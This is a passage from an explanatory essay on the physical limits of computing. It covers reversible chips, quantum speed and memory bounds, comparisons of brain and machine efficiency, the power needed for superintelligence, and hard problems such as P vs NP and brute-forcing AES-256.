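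A factor of 1.41 is 0.15 orders of magnitude. The chip used an old manufacturing process. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley said its logic consisted of simple, unoptimised adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a row). The advance was in the power supply. Science News describes Ice River as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. Frank says the savings would be negligible without both.

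The second chip is meant to have better logic. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire wants a commercially competitive product by 2027 or 2028. Vaire's list of news up to September 2026 contains no results from the second chip. That month, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) said that further demonstrators were still needed.

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen earlier programmes that built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. He blames the inductor, a coil or strip of metal that briefly stores the returning energy and sends it out again. A reversible chip takes in about as much power as an ordinary one and saves energy only because most of that energy flows back, so a chip whose inductor wastes much of the energy on each pass loses much of the saving.

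DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which lose very little energy and store much more of it in the same space. By his calculations, a single layer would be enough for the small chips that control quantum computers and already operate near 4 K. He thinks a B200 would need hundreds of layers.

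## How fast, dense and large a computer can be

A reversible computer might give off almost no heat, but it would still need energy to run fast, even if it could return that energy afterwards. This requirement comes from quantum mechanics and is separate from the Landauer limit. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd used it to calculate how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run. Sandberg cites his result, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, as the bound for any state of matter.

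### Energy and speed

Flipping a bit takes a physical system from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. In the 1990s, Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a minimum time. A quantum system can be in a mixture of states with different energies, and each part of the mixture oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. Let pₙ be the probability of finding the energy Eₙ, counted from the lowest energy the system can have. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

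A = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, or about 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The overlap starts at 1 and has to reach 0 before the two states are fully distinct. For any x from zero upwards, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each part of the mixture and adding up the results gives

Re A ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im A

where E is the average energy, and Re A and Im A are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap. Both parts are zero when A is zero, which therefore cannot happen before t = πħ/2E. A system can make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second, and this is the Margolus–Levitin limit.

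The most energy that a kilogram can supply is mc², or 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules. Lloyd's computer can therefore perform at most

2 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰

operations per second. Sharing the energy among more gates does not change the total, because each gate then runs more slowly. Margolus and Levitin found that a system passing through a long series of distinct states can manage only half this rate, a small correction to a number of this size.

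Simple quantum computers already reach the speed limit set by the energy their gates use, but that energy is a tiny fraction of the energy in their mass. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) adds that living things process information far more slowly than the limit allows, except in some steps of photosynthesis.

The theorem is secure, but Lloyd also assumes that every operation changes the system to a fully distinct state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described systems whose computing speed can become arbitrarily large relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. He concluded that a ceiling on speed also depends on limits to information density and signal speed. Both limits appear to exist, but Lloyd did not derive his figure from them, so it is better treated as an estimate of the ceiling.

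The Berkeley mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit much earlier. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no computer or organism can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. He imagined a machine that represents bits by energy levels. He read Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that telling apart two levels separated by ΔE takes at least a time h/ΔE, so a machine with a total energy of mc² can process at most mc²/h bits per second. For one kilogram this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure.

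Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle, which does not set a minimum time for measuring energy. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (2019) has since derived equivalent limits on firmer grounds. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, objected instead that signals need time to cross a processor, and that one too small for its mass collapses into a black hole. A processor that does one thing at a time therefore cannot exceed about 10⁴³ steps per second, whatever its mass. Lloyd's computer stays within this limit because it spreads its operations over an enormous number of bits.

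### How much a litre can remember

Quantum uncertainty also limits memory. A region with a finite size and a finite energy has only so many states that anyone could tell apart. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein calculated in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits. A one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 cm, so the Bekenstein bound allows it about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd arrived at a much lower number, about 2 × 10³¹, by asking what a litre of matter turned entirely into light could store. The energy of light in a closed container of volume V is

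E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³)

which gives a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. The entropy of this light is 4E/3T, and dividing that by k ln 2 gives the number of bits. Adding other kinds of particle would raise the result only slightly. Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second.

No material could hold such a computer together, because the outward pressure of its light would be more than 200 million times the stress that breaks graphene. The computer would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Lloyd calculated that even with one error in ten billion operations, this would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. At that rate, the computer would use up energy equivalent to its entire mass in less than a nanosecond. It is also unknown how to make such a fireball run a chosen program.

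### Computers made of atoms

Nearly all the energy in ordinary matter is in the mass of its atomic nuclei, where a computer cannot use it. The rest is roughly the energy of chemical bonds. A part that switches 10¹⁵ times a second involves an energy of about 10¹⁵ times Planck's constant, or 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is roughly enough to break a bond in diamond (about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Sandberg therefore puts the limit for molecular computers near 10¹⁵ transitions per second. A kilogram of matter contains about 10²⁵ atoms, so with one bit per atom Lloyd gets a total of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, nearly eleven orders of magnitude below his limit for any state of matter.

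Storage density could still increase by about eight orders of magnitude before reaching its limit. A two-terabyte microSD card weighs around a quarter of a gram, so a kilogram of them holds roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ bits. DNA is much closer to the limit. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg 1999) gives its density as one bit per 32 atoms.

The fastest desktop processors run at about six billion cycles a second, or 6 gigahertz (GHz), a little over five orders of magnitude below the molecular limit. As Sandberg points out in his 2018 paper, individual transistors can switch in about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). That is three orders of magnitude slower than the limit. A processor's cycle takes longer because a signal typically has to pass through a chain of gates and the wires between them in each cycle.

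### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Desktop processors went from about 33 million cycles a second in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004, more than a hundredfold increase. They have gained only a factor of about 1.6 since then, mainly because of heat. A transistor that charges and discharges a capacitance C at voltage V, f times a second, gives off roughly

CV²f

watts. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 why faster chips did not have to get hotter. If engineers made a transistor half as long and half as wide, its capacitance and voltage could also fall by half. It could then run twice as fast on a quarter of the power. Four such transistors fitted into the space of one, so the heat per square centimetre stayed the same.

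This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, lowering the switching threshold by 60 millivolts can increase the leakage as much as tenfold. If the voltage stays fixed, halving a transistor's size and doubling its speed leaves its power unchanged, but four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimetre rises fourfold. The fastest processors of 2004 already gave off about 100 watts per square centimetre. Manufacturers therefore held the clock speed roughly steady and used the additional transistors to build several processors on one chip.

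Better cooling would help only a little. Enthusiasts have briefly run desktop processors at just over 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium, but that speed is still five orders of magnitude below the molecular limit. Getting much closer to that limit would take a different kind of device, with shorter delays in its switches and wires.

The heat problem would be far worse in a computer that used every atom. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the Landauer limit implies that the computer would produce at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 160 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. With one kilowatt of cooling, it could erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second, so it could run at full speed only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁶ erased a bit.

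### The time light takes to cross a computer

Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond. A computer that must combine information from all its parts every nanosecond can be at most 30 cm across, or 15 cm if one end has to send a signal and receive a reply in that time. Light would take 42 milliseconds to pass through a computer the size of the Earth, which is about 12,700 km across. Such a computer could combine information from all its parts only about 23 times a second, or 12 times if each step needed a reply. Each part could run through 42 million nanosecond cycles while a single signal crossed the computer.

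Faster computing therefore means working with less information at a time. Suppose that a computer made of diamond stored one bit in every atom. A processor inside it could receive data from about 2 × 10²⁸ bits within a nanosecond, but from only 2 × 10¹⁰ bits (2.5 gigabytes) within a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because light travels only 300 nanometres in that time.

How much this matters depends on the task. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 steps on one processor, but only 20 rounds if enough processors add pairs at the same time. Other calculations, such as following three stars as they pull on each other, need each step's result before the next can start, so more processors help much less. Lloyd's one-litre computer suits the first kind of task, because each of its bits could flip about ten billion times while light crossed the computer.

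Squeezing the same kilogram into a smaller space would shorten the delay but reduce the memory. Compressed far enough, it would become a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres that could store 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. A signal could then travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. The black hole would evaporate after roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and knowing whether anyone could program it or read the answer would require a theory of quantum gravity that does not yet exist.

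The same delay limits the size of a single mind. Sandberg's 1999 paper puts the time a human mind needs to act as a whole at a tenth of a second or more. A mind at that pace could span 30,000 km, more than twice the width of the Earth, before the speed of light began to slow it down. By the same arithmetic, a mind a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres. Sandberg suggests that larger minds might still work if fast local parts handled most of the processing and slower levels coordinated them, much as people pull a hand away from a hot stove before they are aware of the pain. This is a conjecture, and such a mind might behave more like an organisation than a person.

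### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Sandberg sketched three enormous computers to see how these constraints conflict. Zeus is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could not be much larger, because the pressure at the centre grows with the square of the radius and would crush the bonds of solid diamond at a radius of about 9,760 km.

The processors in Zeus are 0.3 mm across, so that light can cross one in a picosecond. Each has about 100 links to others, and one link in a hundred goes to a distant part of the ball. If the ball grew, the number of processors could rise with the cube of the radius, but the long links would also get longer, so their total volume would rise with the fourth power. In Zeus the links take up 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface. At the size Sandberg gives,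 about 5 × 10²⁸ processors would fit in this layer. His paper gives the number as 5 × 10³⁷, but that many would not fit inside the ball. A signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface, and in that time each processor could complete 30 billion cycles.

Heat is a further constraint, since a ball produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. If a solid ball gives off P watts in every cubic metre and its surface must stay below a temperature T, its radius can be at most

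3σT⁴/P

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At one watt per cubic metre and 1,000 K, this comes to 170 km. Pipes and large radiators could raise the limit, but they would take up space and add delays.

Sandberg instead keeps Zeus at 4 K, where erasing a bit takes very little energy. Space is colder, so Zeus can lose heat without a refrigerator. But a surface this cold radiates only about 10 billion watts, which limits Zeus to erasing 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. If each processor performed one operation per picosecond, only about one operation in 200 million could erase a bit. At room temperature the same surface could radiate the heat from several hundred thousand times as many erasures, but Zeus would then need nearly three times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight.

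Uranos, a swarm of solar collectors and computers, avoids the shortage of surface by spreading out around a Sun-like star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. It could erase nearly 10⁴⁶ bits per second, about 30 trillion times as many as Zeus, but a message between two distant parts would take 11 minutes on average.

Chronos, by contrast, packs half the mass of a star cluster into a ball of quark matter with a radius of about 100 km. Sandberg relies on rotation to stop it from collapsing, but a black hole of that mass would have a radius of some 740,000 km, and no rotation slower than light could hold up anything so far inside it. Zeus and Uranos stay within known physics, and Sandberg suggests combining them. The Uranos swarm would do the computing, and cold balls like Zeus, orbiting outside it, would store the results.

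## The human brain compared with machines

The human brain is the best evidence of how much computing a mind needs, a question that Sandberg's analysis of planet-sized computers does not answer. The brain supports every human mental ability on about 20 watts. Machines could not go far beyond it if it already worked close to a physical limit, but if it is far from the limits, engineers who matched it could keep improving their machines for a long time.

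The brain contains roughly 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to one another with short electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre called the axon at up to about 100 metres per second. At junctions called synapses, it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and people learn largely through changes in synapse strength. Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, and a few reach about 1,000, but on average they fire once a second or less.

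### How much computing would match a brain

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) summarises his study for the foundation Open Philanthropy of how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do. He compares this to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would be enough to build another one. Fewer bricks might also be enough, and the steel bridge itself contains none.

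The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the spikes arriving at synapses. At average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 per second, there are between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ of these every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to compute the effect of each spike, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The same range would allow 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron for computing whether it fires. He assumes that learning fits within this range and that the brain's other chemical signals, most of them slower or less precise, add little.

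Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from parts whose work computers can already do. One image-recognition program needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second. Carlsmith guessed that fully human recognition would take 100 times as much computing, and that this task occupies a hundredth of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the whole brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain, though he calls these guesses "very made-up". Similar calculations based on the retina give between 10¹² and 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

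Two further methods estimate the brain's computation from its energy use and internal communication. At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts could power about 10²¹ 8-bit FLOP per second, or 10¹⁹ with today's multiplier circuits. These figures are not strict upper limits, because the brain need not compute in anything like FLOPs. Comparing the traffic between synapses with the traffic inside supercomputers gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but a looser comparison with a single chip suggests 10¹⁴ or less.

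In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10 per cent. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can access it quickly. Nvidia's B200 can perform more than 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but its memory is far too small to hold 10¹⁴ connection strengths.

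### A speed advantage of 10,000

In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from speed. They take a hundred spikes a second as the top rate for a neuron, and a billion or more switches a second for a transistor. They then suppose that hundreds of transistors represent one neuron's state and have to change 1,000 times, one change after another, for every spike. The machine would still be faster by a factor of

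10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

At that rate it would get through a year of human thought in 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a lower bound on what physics allows, and do not predict how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron. Their calculation covers passing on a spike but leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Nobody knows how many steps that computation takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in series. If neurons fired 1,000 times a second, the advantage would fall to a factor of 1,000. But a transistor can switch in about a picosecond, so a billion switches a second is a conservative figure.

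Vision is a better measure of the brain's speed. People can recognise a complex scene in about a tenth of a second, and Jacob Cannell's forum essay *Brain Efficiency* puts each step at about ten milliseconds, so the brain recognises the scene in roughly a dozen steps. A processor completes at least ten million cycles in the time the brain takes for one step.

Cannell nevertheless argues that faster components are not enough to make a mind faster. An ordinary computer running a brain-sized network has to fetch every connection strength from memory at each step. He puts these at about 10¹⁵ bits, and moving them three centimetres takes about 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. The brain keeps each strength in the synapse that uses it and sends only the spikes, which are about 10,000 times less data. Storing such a network would take around 1,000 graphics chips of the kind sold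 in 2021. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he explains that these chips could not run one copy of a mind 1,000 times faster, but could run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, because each strength, once fetched, can be used for every copy.

This limit applies to chips that keep their memory apart from their arithmetic. A machine that did its arithmetic where it stored the strengths would avoid it, though it would still need energy. At the brain's energy use per operation, thinking 10,000 times faster would take 200 kilowatts. That much heat would destroy a living brain, but 1.2 litres of water a second, warmed by 40 °C, would carry it away. The speed of light would not prevent this either, since Sandberg estimates that a mind that fast could be three kilometres across.

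Biology explains much of the brain's slowness. The Cambridge zoologist Laughlin (2014) argues in *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?* that neurons have to use energy efficiently and that many of the constraints on them are inescapable. Signals also take longer to cross larger brains. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that they take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, and suggests that physics may keep the human brain from evolving into a much more powerful one. These arguments do not carry over to machines, which are not limited by the size of a birth canal or the energy in food.

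Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore probably right about what hardware could do, and Cannell is probably right about what ordinary chips do now. Language models typically write tens of words a second, while people speak two or three. The models are thus about ten times faster at producing words, though this doesn't directly compare how fast they and people think.

### Whether the brain wastes energy

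Cannell's main claim is that the brain's energy efficiency is within about one order of magnitude of the best that any computer of its kind could achieve. According to him, Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit.

Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, representing numbers as amounts of electric charge. If N charged particles carry a signal, their number varies at random by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes at least 256², or about 65,000 particles. He rounds this up to 100,000. Moving each particle takes about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would take 0.16 to 1.6 watts. The brain's wiring, which he puts at about a million kilometres, needs roughly one watt more. He gives the brain's actual consumption as 10 watts.

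If he is right, ordinary hardware that matched the brain would have little room left to improve, and AI could not jump far beyond human ability by designing better chips. If six orders of magnitude of improvement remained, he estimates that achieving them would take another two decades at the present pace, or much less if AI designed the hardware.

In the most direct reply, the 2023 post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil objects that Cannell counts energy for reliability and wiring that a computer could in principle recover. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally has a thermodynamic minimum of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 1/20,000 of Cannell's figure for a synapse. Cannell answered that his claim covered only conventional computers, which lose the energy of every signal, and accepted that he should say so each time.

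Other critics doubt that the brain is close even to that. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, one participant pointed out that about 10,000 molecules carry each spike across a synapse, and that thousands of ions flood through the cell membrane and have to be pumped out again. Cannell replied that a synapse needs many particles to store a number, multiply by it and adjust it precisely. The participant did not accept that this explained so many. Cannell's estimate depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits, which he took mainly from artificial networks. Measurements in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, suggest about five bits, which would need 64 times fewer particles. His estimate would then rest almost entirely on the wiring. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert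 expects that sending one bit along an axon is very far from the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near the Landauer limit.

A rough comparison is possible by dividing Carlsmith's central estimate by 20 watts.

| | 8-bit FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| B200 chip at its peak | 4.5 × 10¹² |
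| Brain, if its work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Best silicon chips, from Ho and colleagues' estimate | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer limit, by Forethought's estimate | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

By these figures, the brain is about 11 times as efficient as a B200, 24 times less efficient than silicon might become, and nearly six orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit. So Cannell and Yudkowsky could both be roughly right, but about different limits. However, across Carlsmith's range, the brain could be anywhere from nine times less efficient than a B200 to four times as efficient as the best future silicon.

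The dispute also matters less than its length suggests. A commenter on Cannell's essay compared brains to birds, which fly very efficiently. An airliner uses far more energy but crosses the Atlantic sooner. In the prize discussion, another participant noted that a machine could use 1,000 times the brain's power and still cost less to run than the minimum wage. Its 20 kilowatts would cost $2 to $3 an hour at 10 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell agrees that wages far exceed the cost of energy, but notes that the world's entire electricity supply would run only about 250 million such machines. Energy use on this scale would limit the number of artificial minds people could run much more than the capability of any one of them.

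### The claim that a superintelligence would need too much power

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a much more pessimistic result. They estimate the power a superintelligence would need as

E = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the 12 watts they allow for a brain, f is how much less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They set f at 2.7 × 10¹³, G at 8 billion and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The answer is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, more than 40 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Surpassing a single person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

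Nearly all of this comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan based on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, which scales up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, so they multiplied by 30,000 again. They mistakenly used 900 million as the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts, which is 225 million, but a factor of four hardly matters here.

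The estimate depends heavily on the choice of a brain simulation. Blue Brain's researchers wanted to learn how nerve tissue works, so they modelled its cells and molecules in detail. Stiefel and Coggan compare intelligence to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. By that comparison, they measured the energy needed to simulate the ox rather than to pull the cart. They accept that a machine could leave out biological detail, and suggest that this might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000. That saving alone would bring the power for a mind three times as capable as one person down to 0.97 trillion watts, below American capacity. Correcting the slip as well would bring it down to 0.24 trillion.

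The saving could be far larger. Forethought estimates that present chips perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain would take 100 watts, and his range of estimates would take between one watt and 10 kilowatts. With 100 watts per brain and the same values for G and s, the formula gives 2.4 trillion watts for a machine three times as capable as all of humanity. That is about twice American capacity, and Stiefel and Coggan's answer is more than three trillion times larger. Real chips would use more power because they rarely reach their peak rates.

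The systems in use in 2026 also draw much less power than the formula implies. Nvidia sells its Rubin chips in racks of 72. At the reported power per chip, a rack draws 130 to 165 kilowatts, and it performs up to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit FLOP per second, more than ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. One rack can serve many people at once. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in 43 seconds. A model that works on a problem for hours uses far more. The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt, nearly a million times less than Stiefel and Coggan's figure for the power needed to surpass one person.

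They would reply that writing text does not show human intelligence, and that matching the whole range of human abilities takes as much computation as the brain performs. The power of present systems cannot settle whether that is true. But to support the claim, they would need evidence that a mind requires the detail of a simulated cell, and the amount of computation it takes to simulate cells is not evidence of that.

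### Learning, and how much better software could become

The brain's clearest advantage over machines is that it learns from less data. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words by age 64. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion word fragments in 2024, roughly 1,000 times as many words. People need fewer words partly because they also see and touch the things they hear about.

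Board games allow a cleaner comparison. According to Cannell, a Go professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training, while AlphaGo needed 400,000 to reach champion level. He thinks its successor AlphaZero needed only 40,000, but this appears to be an arithmetical error. He describes 100,000 rounds of training on about 4,000 positions each. That is 400 million positions, not the four million he gives, and is equivalent to four million games.

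Cannell doubts that software could go far beyond the brain. He argues that evolution shaped the brain's learning methods as well as its hardware, and that artificial networks trained on images develop features much like those in the visual cortex. A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* considers this argument much weaker than the one about hardware, because it shows efficiency in vision but little about general reasoning. Another critic suggests that slow neurons kept evolution from finding some good methods. A programmer who has only two processor cycles to calculate a sine must look it up in an enormous table, but with 200 cycles a short formula will do. The brain recognises a picture in about a dozen steps, so it may be full of such tables. Cannell replies that methods with many steps in series have to move more data and so use more energy.

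Forethought has estimated how much software could improve, measured in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Software that learns equally well from a tenth of the computation therefore counts the same as ten times the hardware. A person who learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses 10²⁴ FLOP. In February 2025, Forethought assumed that a future GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ FLOP to train, because the increase from GPT-4 would be as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of its operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for software efficiency to improve by five orders of magnitude.

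Forethought then adds 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for learning better than people do. People spend little of their lives in focused study and could learn from much better material. Their brains have to meet biological constraints, they can share knowledge only through language, and some people learn far better than others. Evolution, a blind search, is also unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, and Forethought takes the midpoint, 13.

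Only the length of a human life is measured here. The 10¹⁵ comes from Carlsmith, and his range alone moves the result by two orders of magnitude either way. Forethought assumes for convenience that a FLOP is equally useful in a brain and in a model. Its range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude comes from a text that Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the note, had not yet published when the note appeared. The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which gives every infant a brain that is already good at learning.

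The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP looks too high. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it has not disclosed the computing behind its leading models since it stopped doing so with GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That was then the largest training run Epoch knew of. Hardware gives another check. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules in 100 days. If half of that energy reaches the chips, and they run at 40 per cent of their peak, B200s could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP and Rubins about twice as many. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore need several such sites, or well over a year at one.

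A model that reaches the same capability with a smaller training run is a more efficient learner, so it has less room to improve. If 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model as capable as the one Forethought had in mind, the gap to a human lifetime is 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total room for improvement falls to between 7 and 15 orders of magnitude. Most of that total is Davidson's estimate of how far a learner could surpass the brain, and there is no working example of such a learner.

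## Problems that stay hard for any computer

Better software can speed up learning and many other tasks, but some problems need a minimum number of steps on any hardware. Sorting is one of the few for which mathematicians have proved a useful minimum.

A program that sorts N items by comparing pairs needs at least log₂ N! comparisons in the worst case. With fewer, at least two of the N! possible starting orders would produce the same sequence of outcomes. The program would then rearrange both in the same way, and at least one would come out wrong. For large N the minimum is approximately

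N log₂ N − 1.44N

Sorting a million items takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort never needs more than 18.95 million, so the best method could save at most 2.5 per cent of its comparisons. The proof covers only programs that compare items with each other. A program that sorts whole numbers of a fixed length can instead put them into piles by their last digit, then by each earlier digit in turn. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of items.

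### P and NP

Computer scientists call a problem easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains the easy yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains those for which a computer can easily check a proposed solution, whether or not it can easily find one.

The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition, called a clause, has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one combination of values is quick, but there are 2ⁿ combinations. With 100 variables, a machine that tested 10¹⁸ combinations a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

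In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that every problem in NP can be translated into a satisfiability problem of this kind with a moderate amount of computation. Computer scientists have found thousands of problems in NP that every other NP problem can be translated into this way, and they call them NP-complete. An easy method for any of them would give an easy method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

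Most specialists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November. A proof would have to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and attempts often fail to do so. Allender and Williams's *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) rejected a published proof for making an unwarranted assumption about all programs that solve satisfiability problems.

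### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. One could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

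Five years earlier, Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem about mathematics. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers impossible to prove or disprove.

Both theorems would bind a superintelligence, but they rule out only methods that work in every case. An engineer needs to know whether one particular program stops, and can usually write it so that a proof is possible. In 2006 Microsoft researchers described a tool called Terminator that found such proofs automatically for Windows device drivers. A real computer also has finite memory, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Watching it for long enough would in principle show which, although the number of possible states doubles with every added bit of memory.

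### Trying every key of a cipher

A large enough number of steps can turn a mathematical limit into a physical one. The widely used cipher AES-256 scrambles messages with a key of 256 bits. An attacker who can only guess would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷. Suppose that a computer erases just one bit for each key it counts. At room temperature, the Landauer limit makes the cost

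1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ J

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which comes to 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime of about ten billion years. Just counting through the keys, without testing any of them, would take nearly three trillion times that much energy.

A reversible counter could avoid this energy requirement because it erases nothing. But at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, a computer with the mass of the Earth would still take about 60,000 years just to count.

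In 1996 Lov Grover of Bell Labs found a faster search for quantum computers. The computer starts in a mixture of all N keys, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. (The square of a key's amplitude is the probability that a measurement will find that key.) Each round reverses the sign of the correct key's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first, this raises the correct one by about 2/√N per round. After roughly

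(π/4)√N

rounds, a measurement almost certainly gives the correct key.

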